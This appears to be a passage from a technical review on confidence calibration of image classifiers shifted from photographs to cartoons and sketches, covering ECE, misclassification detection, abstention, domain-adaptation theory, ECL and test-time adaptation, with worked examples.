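Models that were more accurate on unfamiliar pictures also tended to be better calibrated on them. This pattern held within model families and across several test sets. Part of the link is unavoidable, because a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 points, while one that is right 30% of the time can be overconfident by up to 70. Minderer and colleagues add that random noise in a model's output would worsen both accuracy and calibration.

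On photographs, larger networks in most families were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones, but on heavily corrupted photographs they were better calibrated. On ImageNet-R, more accurate networks tended to be better calibrated. Larger networks were usually more accurate, which suggests that they were better calibrated there too.

ViT and MLP-Mixer did best overall. Models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on photographs generally kept that position on the shifted test sets. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major cause of the differences between model families, because network size and the amount of pretraining explained little of them. A BiT network had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million pictures.

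That 1.8% was measured on photographs, however, which weakens the argument for drawings. A collection of 300 million pictures probably contains many drawings, which would improve calibration little on photographs but could improve it a lot on cartoons. The ViT and MLP-Mixer models were trained on large collections of this kind, so their good results on ImageNet-R are not evidence about networks trained only on photographs.

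The results are less consistent across the five PyTorch networks. ViT-B/32 had the highest ECE on photographs and the lowest on sketches, while Swin-B, also a transformer, had the highest on sketches. For these networks, calibration on photographs would have been a poor guide to calibration on sketches.

Underconfidence on photographs may explain part of this reversal. Minderer and colleagues describe such underconfidence in a family of networks trained with *label smoothing*, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one and so reduces the network's confidence. Suppose one network's confidence on photographs is five points below its accuracy, and another's matches exactly. If moving to cartoons raises confidence relative to accuracy by 15 points in both, the first ends up 10 points overconfident and the second 15. The first then looks better calibrated on cartoons, although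 the shift affected both equally. Fitting a temperature on photographs first would remove most of that advantage.

### How the number of bins can reverse a ranking

ECE depends on the number of bins. With few bins, overconfident and underconfident predictions can fall in the same bin and cancel out, which makes ECE too low. With many bins, each holds few predictions, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy make ECE too high.

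Minderer and colleagues derive the second error for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. Let *C* be the confidence of a prediction, and let *A* be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a bin of *n* predictions with true mean confidence γ and true accuracy α, the expected squared gap is

$$(\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\bigl(\operatorname{Var}[A] + \operatorname{Var}[C] - 2\operatorname{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

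The first term is the real calibration error and the second is the contribution of chance. Var[*A*] equals α(1 − α), which is largest when the accuracy α is 50%. The covariance reduces the chance term, and it is higher when the network is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Chance therefore raises ECE with many bins more for a network that is right half the time than for one that is nearly always right.

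In an invented example, two networks each classify 10,000 cartoons, and each network gives every cartoon the same confidence. The last two rows show the expected value of ordinary ECE.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Confidence | 53% | 95% |
| True calibration error | 3 points | 5 points |
| Expected ECE, 10 bins of 1,000 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Expected ECE, 1,000 bins of 10 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

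Network A is better calibrated and has the lower ECE with 10 bins, but with 1,000 bins Network B appears better. Minderer and colleagues found such a reversal with real BiT networks on photographs. More accurate networks had higher ECE than less accurate ones with some numbers of bins and lower ECE with others.

The ImageNet-R measurements used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, or about 300 renditions in each. With bins of this size, a perfectly calibrated network with an accuracy near 50% in every bin would show an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 2.3% by chance. That could easily change the order of two well-calibrated networks, but chance adds little to an ECE of 20% or more on sketches, because the real gap between confidence and accuracy is large.

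As a check, Minderer and colleagues repeated their comparison using the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, neither of which needs bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a network's probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). The relations between families stayed largely the same, including on ImageNet-R.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

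Using confidence to pick out wrong answers is known as *misclassification detection*. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, tested how well CLIP's confidence does this, using ViT-B/16. Three of their measures are:

- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%.
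- **FPR95** is the share of wrong answers that pass when the threshold is low enough to let 95% of right answers pass. Lower is better.
- **AURC** is the average error rate among accepted answers as the user moves from accepting only the most confident answer to accepting all of them. Lower is better.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Test pictures | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Photographs | 69.7% | 81.5% | 20.7% |
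| Zero-shot | ImageNet-R | 87.0% | 60.3% | 8.4% |
| CoOp, 16 pictures per class | ImageNet-R | 88.3% | 57.8% | 6.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 16 pictures per class | ImageNet-R | 88.4% | 56.3% | 6.3% |

CLIP's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well on renditions. This doesn't show that its confidence indicates errors better on renditions than on photographs, because the photographs come from 1,000 classes and the renditions from only 200. With 1,000 classes, many errors are mix-ups between similar breeds, and CLIP may be nearly as confident in those as in its right answers.

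The last two rows come from methods that adapt CLIP with a few labelled pictures, apparently photographs. CoOp replaces the wording of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" with numbers that training can adjust. Zeng and colleagues also take several random crops of each picture and find the one least similar to the phrase for its class, for example a crop of a dog photograph that shows mostly lawn. They then train CLIP to be less confident about such crops. On ImageNet-R, their AUROC was only 0.1 points higher than CoOp's.

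The same study includes results for ImageNet-Sketch, but they are hard to trust. The measures it reports are enough to calculate accuracy. If *r* is the error rate, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of

$$r + (1 - r)\ln(1 - r)$$

and Zeng and colleagues also list how far each AURC is above that minimum. For zero-shot CLIP on photographs, the calculation gives an accuracy of 66.7%, exactly as published. For CoOp on sketches it gives about 71%, almost the same as CoOp's accuracy on photographs, and the other measures for sketches nearly repeat those for photographs too. Zero-shot CLIP would have an accuracy of about 60% on sketches, compared with the 42.3% that Mayilvahanan and colleagues report for CLIP's ViT-B/32. The sketch results may come partly from the wrong pictures.

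CLIP's training images came from the web and almost certainly included drawings, so its ImageNet-R results don't show how well a network trained on photographs would rank its answers by confidence. ResNet-50's low ECE after temperature scaling doesn't show this either, since a network can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well.

### Refusing to answer

When the network's confidence is low, a user can have a person classify the picture instead. Researchers call this *abstention* or *selective prediction*. The ImageNet-R results imply that zero-shot CLIP is about 72.3% accurate, so it gets about 723 of 1,000 renditions right and 277 wrong. If the user sets the confidence threshold to keep 95% of the right answers, about 687 of the 723 remain.

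| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 687 | 167 | 854 |
| Passed to a person | 36 | 110 | 146 |

Of the 854 accepted answers, 687 (80%) are correct and 167 are wrong. The person checks 146 pictures and catches 110 errors. Checking is worthwhile if missing one error is worse than the work of checking 146/110, or about 1.3, pictures.

Minderer and colleagues used penalties like these to compare eight pairs of networks on both photographs and ImageNet-R. In each pair, one network was more accurate and the other was better calibrated. The more accurate network had the lower penalty except in a few cases where the user rejected a very large share of the pictures. They conclude that people in this situation should choose the most accurate network available.

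Their test fixes the share of pictures to reject, so only the order of the confidences matters. A network that is 30 points too confident about every cartoon loses nothing, as long as the order is right. Calibration matters more when the user chooses a confidence threshold from the costs. If an error costs *c* times as much as a check, accepting an answer with confidence *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and the user should accept it only if

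$$p \ge 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

The invented classifier's predictions on 100 cartoons fell into two bins, 60 at a confidence of 0.95 and 40 at 0.55. With *c* = 5, the threshold is 0.8, so the user accepts the first 60 and checks the other 40. Only 36 of the 60 are right, which brings the total to 24 × 5 + 40 = 160 units. Without overconfidence, the confidence for those 60 would have been 0.60, below the threshold, and the user would have checked all 100 cartoons for 100 units, the same total as with no network.

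Given the differences between styles in *Beyond calibration*, a threshold that works for sketched animals would probably let through more errors on cartoon ones.

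## Predicting and correcting errors without labelled drawings

With labelled cartoons, researchers can count a network's errors and fit a temperature that removes most of its overconfidence. Doing either without labels requires assuming that some property of the photographs also holds for the cartoons. Theorists have identified sufficient assumptions, but drawings often violate them.

### A bound on the error

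The best-known result comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two classes, such as telling cats from dogs. Let ε_s(*h*) and ε_t(*h*) be the error rates of a classifier *h* on the source and target domains, and let *H* be the family of classifiers that training could produce. Then

$$\varepsilon_t(h) \le \varepsilon_s(h) + D + \lambda$$

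where

$$D = \max_{h',\,h'' \in H} \bigl|P_s(h'(X) \neq h''(X)) - P_t(h'(X) \neq h''(X))\bigr|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\bigl[\varepsilon_s(h') + \varepsilon_t(h')\bigr]$$

*D* is the divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of photographs and some fraction of sketches, and *D* is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. λ is the lowest combined error on photographs and sketches that a single classifier in the family can achieve, so it is small only if one classifier could do well on both.

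A flexible family of networks makes *D* very large. One network might separate cats from dogs correctly, while another gives the same answers on photographs and the opposite answers on sketches. The second network only has to recognise sketches, which is easy because they are black lines on white paper. If it recognises 98% of sketches and mistakes 2% of photographs for sketches, the two networks disagree on those pictures, and *D* is at least 0.96. With an error rate of 3% on photographs, the upper bound on the sketch error is then at least 99%. Guessing would be wrong only half the time, so the inequality is true but too weak to rule out even results much worse than guessing.

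Domain-adversarial training aims to make *D* small by producing features that don't indicate whether a picture is a photograph or a sketch. But λ can grow if training places sketched dogs near photographed horses, and nobody can compute λ without labels for the sketches.

### Reweighting photographs

Importance weighting uses labelled photographs to estimate what would happen on cartoons, by counting the most cartoon-like photographs more heavily. If covariate shift holds and *w*(*x*) = *P*_t(*x*)/*P*_s(*x*), the average loss on the target domain is

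$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(X, Y)] = \mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(X, Y)]$$

The loss ℓ could be the number of errors, which gives an estimate of accuracy on cartoons. It could also be the negative log-likelihood, and minimising its weighted average then gives a temperature meant for cartoons.

A common way to get the weights is to train a second classifier to tell photographs from cartoons, using equal numbers of photographs and unlabelled cartoons. If it gives a picture probability *q* of being a cartoon, the picture's weight is *q*/(1 − *q*).

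Suppose that 999 of 1,000 labelled photographs have *q* = 0.01, and one photograph of a shiny plastic giraffe has *q* = 0.99. The ordinary photographs get a weight of about 0.01 each, or 10 altogether, and the giraffe gets a weight of 99, which is 91% of the total. The estimated accuracy on cartoons therefore depends almost entirely on whether the network classified the giraffe correctly. If *q* for the giraffe were 0.999, its weight would be ten times larger. The equation fails for cartoons that don't look like any photograph, because no weight on the photographs can represent them.

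Dong and colleagues give this instability as a reason to avoid importance weighting. They tested TransCal, a calibration method that uses such weighting, and its results on drawings were erratic. On PACS cartoons, it lowered DenseNet-121's ECE from 18.4% to 11.3% but left ResNet-50's at about 25%. These networks were trained on paintings and sketches as well as photographs. A training set of photographs alone would probably overlap even less with cartoons.

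### When calibration carries over

To keep confidence accurate, the two domains don't have to look alike. Let *r*(*x*) be the true chance that the network's answer to image *x* is right, and let *c* be a level of confidence. In either domain, accuracy at confidence *c* is the average of *r* over the images that get that confidence. Calibration is therefore the same in both domains exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_s(X \mid c)}[r(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_t(X \mid c)}[r(X)] \quad\text{for every } c$$

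This is the *expectation consistency condition*, in its version for the predicted class. If answers given at a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time on photographs, they must also be right 80% of the time on cartoons, and likewise at every other level. The condition nearly restates what it means for calibration to carry over, but it makes clear that cartoons may get a confidence of 0.8 far less often than photographs do, and for entirely different reasons.

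In an invented example, a network classifies some images of elephants and dogs with a confidence of 0.8. It is correct for 90% of these elephants and 60% of these dogs.

| Pictures with a confidence of 0.8 | Elephants | Dogs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 | 100 | 80% |
| Cartoons, same mix | 40 | 20 | 80% |
| Cartoons, reversed mix | 20 | 40 | 70% |

The network stays calibrated when the mix of animals is the same, but it is ten points overconfident when the mix is reversed, even though it is as reliable as before on each animal.

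The example also assumes that the network is right equally often about cartoon and photographed elephants that it classifies with the same confidence. Covariate shift doesn't guarantee this, because it keeps the correct labels fixed but doesn't limit how often the network gets them wrong. If the network were right about only 40% of the cartoon elephants that it classified with 0.8 confidence, accuracy with the original mix would be 47%.

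Meeting the condition doesn't make a network well calibrated either. Dong and colleagues construct a case in which calibration is poor before the shift and stays the same after it. A confidence of 0.75 goes with an accuracy of 50% in both domains.

### Ambiguous sketches

Two collections may label the same crude sketch differently even when both go by what the artist meant. Suppose 5% of people asked to draw a dog and 5% of people asked to draw a horse produce the same crude figure. In a collection with equal numbers of dogs and horses, the figure was meant as a dog half the time. In a collection with four dogs for every horse, it was meant as a dog 80% of the time. Because the chance that the same image is a dog differs between the collections, this isn't covariate shift.

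A network that gives the figure a 50% probability of being a dog would be calibrated for the first collection and underconfident for the second. Dong and colleagues exclude shifts of this kind from the scope of their method. The problem hardly arises for clear cartoons, because a clear drawing of an elephant can be identified however common elephants are in the collection.

### Correcting confidence with unlabelled drawings

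Dong and colleagues turned their condition into a training penalty, the *expectation consistency loss* (ECL). They add a second output to the network that estimates *r*(*x*), the chance that the main answer is right, and train it on labelled source pictures. They then sort pictures from both domains into bins by confidence. If *n*ⱼ of the *n* target pictures fall in bin *j*, the penalty for the predicted class is

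$$\sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\hat{r}_{s,j} - \hat{r}_{t,j}\bigr|$$

where the two terms inside the bars are the average estimates for source and target pictures in that bin. Training minimises this penalty together with the ordinary classification loss. If cartoons at a confidence of 0.8 seem less likely to be right than photographs at 0.8, the network learns to move them to a different level of confidence.

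The method needs unlabelled target pictures during training, so it is a form of domain adaptation. Its weak point is the estimate of *r* for cartoons, which comes from an output that was never trained on labelled cartoons. If that estimate is too optimistic, the penalty can reach zero while the network is still overconfident.

The table compares ECE for ECL and three other methods that need no target labels. DRL also uses the ratio between the two domains, but with distributionally robust learning, which allows for unfavourable cases. PseudoCal blends pictures to make artificial target data, then applies the calibration from these to the real target pictures. The last column gives the ECE after a correction with target labels.

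| Test pictures | Network | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | ECL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS cartoons | ResNet-50 | 25.2% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| PACS cartoons | DenseNet-121 | 11.3% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| PACS cartoons | Wide ResNet-50 | 23.7% | 8.4% | 16.2% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| PACS sketches | ResNet-50 | 11.4% | 16.2% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| PACS sketches | DenseNet-121 | 9.1% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
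| PACS sketches | Wide ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-152 | 60.1% | 33.3% | 17.3% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | DenseNet-161 | 58.4% | 36.9% | 13.2% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-L | 32.7% | 27.1% | 15.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

With a temperature fitted on the source domain, these networks had an ECE of 18% to 25% on PACS drawings and more than 50% on ImageNet-Sketch. On average, ECL closed 80% to 90% of the gap between this ECE and the ECE obtained with target labels. Three training losses that improve calibration using only source labels did no better than the source temperature, so the gain evidently comes from using unlabelled drawings. ECL raised or lowered accuracy on the drawings by less than two percentage points.

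ECL had the lowest ECE of the four methods in every row, but its lead over PseudoCal was often smaller than the variation between runs. PseudoCal did much worse than ECL only on cartoons with Wide ResNet-50, where its ECE was 16.2%. Someone without labelled cartoons could not tell whether PseudoCal had worked as well as it did for DenseNet-121 or as badly as it did for Wide ResNet-50.

For DenseNet-121 on cartoons, ECL matches target labels only when the error is measured on the predicted class. When Dong and colleagues checked the probabilities for every class, the error was 7.1% with ECL and 1.3% with target labels. The uncorrected networks in these tests were also unusually overconfident, which left more room for improvement than a well-trained network would. ECL cannot remove 40 points of ECE from a network that starts with 22%, for example.

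### Correcting confidence without any drawings

Often the drawings aren't available in advance. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways of correcting confidence after training and five training losses, using 420 networks. Only one of its eight tasks includes drawings. That task uses DomainNet's photographs for training and its clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches for testing. Three of the other tasks use ordinary photographs, including pictures from wildlife cameras, and four use medical images such as chest X-rays. The paper's advice is therefore about dataset shift in general, and is based only partly on drawings.

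For a single network, they recommend adding a few unrelated pictures when fitting the temperature. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the labelled calibration pictures. A texture belongs to none of the classes, so its target is a probability of 1/*K* for each of the *K* classes. The temperature then minimises

$$\sum_{\text{labelled photographs}} -\ln p_{y}(x; T) \;+\; \sum_{\text{textures}} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\ln p_k(x; T)$$

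where *p*_y is the probability of the correct class. If the network classifies a picture of cracked mud as an elephant with high confidence, the second sum is large, and a higher temperature reduces it. The textures don't resemble the shifted pictures, and they don't have to. In all eight tasks, correction methods fitted with textures gave the best calibration under shift for networks trained from scratch. Simple temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts.

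Raising the temperature often makes confidence on ordinary photographs less accurate. If cartoons need a higher temperature than photographs, no single temperature is right for both, so the choice depends on how often cartoons will turn up. Because the same temperature applies to every picture, adding textures can lower a network's confidence overall without lowering it more for cartoons than for photographs.

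Roschewitz and colleagues describe a related approach from earlier work that fits the correction on randomly altered photographs. How well it works depends on how closely the alterations resemble the real shift. For cartoons, the correction could be fitted on photographs converted into cartoons by a program, but networks classify these more accurately than artists' cartoons, so the temperature would probably still be too low.

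Roschewitz and colleagues got better results by averaging the probabilities of three networks (an *ensemble*). Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that a cartoon shows a dog, while the third gives 0.1 to dog and 0.9 to horse. The average for dog is 0.6, much lower than any single network's confidence. On an ordinary photograph of a dog, all three would probably give dog a high probability, so the average would stay high. An ensemble can therefore lower confidence specifically on pictures that its networks classify differently.

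Ensembles were best calibrated under shift when each network had its own temperature, applied before averaging. Fitting one temperature to the ensemble afterwards worked better on ordinary test pictures but worse under shift, perhaps because it partly reverses the drop in confidence that comes from the networks disagreeing. Adding textures often made ensembles worse.

Ensembles of photo-trained networks may help less with sketches than with other distribution shifts, because such networks tend to fail on the same sketches. If they also give the same wrong answer, averaging their predictions won't lower their confidence.

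The best-calibrated networks in the study started from large pretrained models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the advantage to the pretraining, not the size of the models. These three were trained on web images, so part of their advantage on clip art and sketches may come from drawings in the pretraining data.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy on unlabelled pictures is the network's *average confidence* on them. It is correct whenever overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, and its error never exceeds the ECE.

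*Average thresholded confidence* uses labelled photographs to find a cut-off. If the network is right about 90% of the photographs, the cut-off *t* is the confidence that 90% of the photographs exceed. The estimated accuracy on *n* cartoons with confidences *c*ᵢ is the share above the same cut-off:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_i > t]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the confidence exceeds *t* and 0 otherwise.

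The invented classifier described earlier was right about 90% of photographs but only 50 of 100 cartoons. Its confidence was 0.95 on 60 of the cartoons and 0.55 on the other 40. Suppose its confidence was above 0.7 on 90% of the photographs.

| Method | Estimated accuracy on cartoons | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 79% | 29 points too high |
| Average thresholded confidence | 60% | 10 points too high |
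| Labels | 50% | none |

The cut-off gives a better estimate here because it doesn't treat a confidence of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right. The estimate is exact when the number of wrong answers above the cut-off equals the number of right answers below it. Among these cartoons, 24 wrong answers are above and 14 right ones are below, which accounts for the error of 10 points. The cut-off also has to come from photographs scored with the same list of classes as the drawings. A cut-off from all 1,000 ImageNet classes wouldn't suit ImageNet-R, because restricting the answers to 200 classes changes the confidences.

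Uncorrected average confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy on real drawings. For the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Sketch, it would probably be about double the true accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50's average confidence on PACS cartoons could be off by as much as 25 points with a temperature from the source domain, but by at most about 5.5 points after training with ECL. On ImageNet-Sketch, errors of 12 to 15 points would still be possible even with ECL.

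Confidence is more useful for comparing batches of pictures. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, found a correlation of 0.92 between CLIP's confidence on a batch and its accuracy on that batch. A strong correlation would help someone find the batches with the most errors, but it wouldn't give the number of errors, since a network that is 30 points too confident on every batch could have a perfect correlation.

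No method can correctly estimate a network's accuracy from unlabelled sketches for every collection. Suppose two people label the same ambiguous sketches, one by the artist's intention and the other by viewers' answers. The network's accuracy will differ between the two sets of labels even though its confidences are the same, so any single estimate made without the labels must be wrong for at least one set.

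### Adapting the network while it classifies

*Test-time adaptation* changes a network, or the way it computes its answers, using the unlabelled pictures it has to classify. Many methods do this by minimising the *entropy* of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the *K* classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

With three classes, entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1.10 when each has a third. The dog with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 has an entropy of about 0.52. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), Tent, one of the earliest and simplest methods, lowers entropy by adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal responses.

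Entropy depends on the network's answers but not on the correct labels. Suppose a network gives a cartoon horse a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for horse. The entropy changes with each logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)$$

which is −0.10 for dog and +0.10 for horse. Lowering the entropy of this picture therefore raises the dog logit and lowers the horse logit, and would do the same if the picture really showed a dog. Considered alone, each picture moves further towards the answer the network already favours.

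Accuracy can still improve because all the pictures share the same adjustments. If the classifier already labels most cartoon horses correctly, an adjustment that makes it more confident in those answers may also correct the horses it misclassified. On ImageNet-Sketch, however, an ordinary ResNet-50 gets more than three quarters of the pictures wrong, so most of them would shift the adjustments towards a wrong answer.

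### Accuracy after adaptation

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 adaptation methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. TPT makes many altered copies of each picture, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the wording of the class phrases to minimise entropy across them. C-TPT adds a constraint meant to improve calibration. TPS adjusts the numbers that represent each class, and BATCLIP adapts the encoders. OnZeta and BCA reuse information from earlier pictures, including estimates of how common each class is.

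| Method | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| TPT | 76.5% | 47.9% |
| C-TPT | 71.7% | 44.0% |
| TPS | 79.3% | 50.3% |
| BATCLIP | 76.0% | 44.3% |
| OnZeta | 75.5% | 52.1% |
| BCA | 75.3% | 35.8% |

TPS raised accuracy the most on ImageNet-R, by 5.3 points, and OnZeta raised it the most on ImageNet-Sketch, by 6.0 points. C-TPT lowered accuracy on both, and BCA lost more than ten points on ImageNet-Sketch while gaining slightly on ImageNet-R. CLIP's training data almost certainly included drawings, so these results don't show how much adaptation would help a network trained on photographs.

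Tent itself raised average accuracy only slightly, from 57.2% to 57.6%, over four test sets, two of which were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. DeYO, a related but more selective method, reached 57.9%. On photographs damaged by effects such as noise and blur, DeYO raised accuracy from 25.5% to 35.0%. Huang and colleagues explain that such damage changes low-level image statistics, which normalisation layers can correct, but that these layers help less with more abstract changes. They are unlikely to correct for a cartoonist's enlargement of a head, for example.

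*DOME* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for entropy minimisation. Its method gives the classifier a description of each picture's style and then minimises entropy, and it had the best accuracy of the methods compared on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. But the network that produces the descriptions was itself trained on many drawings. It started from CLIP and was then trained on cartoons, sketches and paintings from ImageNet-R, using style labels but no class labels.

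Choosing the settings is also difficult without labels. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy differed by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS between the best and worst learning rates they tried, about as much as the best methods gained on renditions. Low entropy isn't a reliable guide to good settings. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO on blurred photographs that differed only in their random starting point and ended with almost the same entropy (0.247 and 0.241), but with accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%.

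Errors can also build up. TPT normally resets after every picture. When Huang and colleagues let its changes accumulate, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 pictures and eventually to about 3%. A network can reach zero entropy by giving every picture the same answer with full confidence, so some methods add a term that rewards varied answers across a batch. This term suits a batch of mixed animals better than one that contains only dogs.

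### More confident wrong answers

In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of adaptation on confidence from its effect on accuracy. They took pictures from ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, and looked only at those CLIP classified the same way before and after adaptation, so that accuracy couldn't change.

| Method | Share of answers unchanged | Rise in mean confidence | Rise in ECE |
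|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 83% | 12.9 points | 10.5 points |
| TPS | 66% | 29.7 points | 20.3 points |
| TDA | 90% | 8.8 points | 8.6 points |
| DPE | 61% | 29.5 points | 19.2 points |

TPS raised confidence in the answers it left unchanged by almost 30 points, without making any more of them correct. It was also the most accurate method on ImageNet-R, so a user who chose an adaptation method by accuracy alone could end up with a badly overconfident network. TDA, which stores features of earlier pictures instead of retraining the network, also raised confidence without justification. Jiang and colleagues found that ECE tended to rise more on datasets where entropy fell more.

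Adaptation can also make confidence less reliable for ranking answers. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, mixed damaged photographs of ten familiar classes with pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of them. Tent raised accuracy on the familiar classes from 81.7% to 85.3%, but it lowered the probability that a picture from a familiar class had higher confidence than a house number from 77.9% to 70.0%. If drawings behave the same way, an adapted network would classify more cartoon dogs correctly, but its confidence would be less useful for detecting a cartoon fox that fits none of its classes.

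Tent can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *MIRA* (2026), its confidence on foggy photographs stayed above its accuracy with ResNet-34 but below it with EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network. The gap did not close in either case as adaptation went on.

Jiang and colleagues propose a correction that needs no labels. For each picture, they compare the entropy before and after adaptation. If it has fallen, they divide the adapted logits by the smallest temperature that restores the original entropy:

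$$T^{*} = \min\bigl\{T \ge 1 : H(\operatorname{softmax}(z_{\text{adapted}}/T)) = H(p_{\text{original}})\bigr\}$$

The correction does not change the adapted answer, so any gain in accuracy remains. Across 15 datasets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it gave CLIP ViT-B/16 the lowest average ECE of the after-the-fact corrections compared. The method restores the uncertainty CLIP had before adaptation, so if CLIP was already too sure that a cartoon horse was a dog, the corrected prediction will be about as sure.
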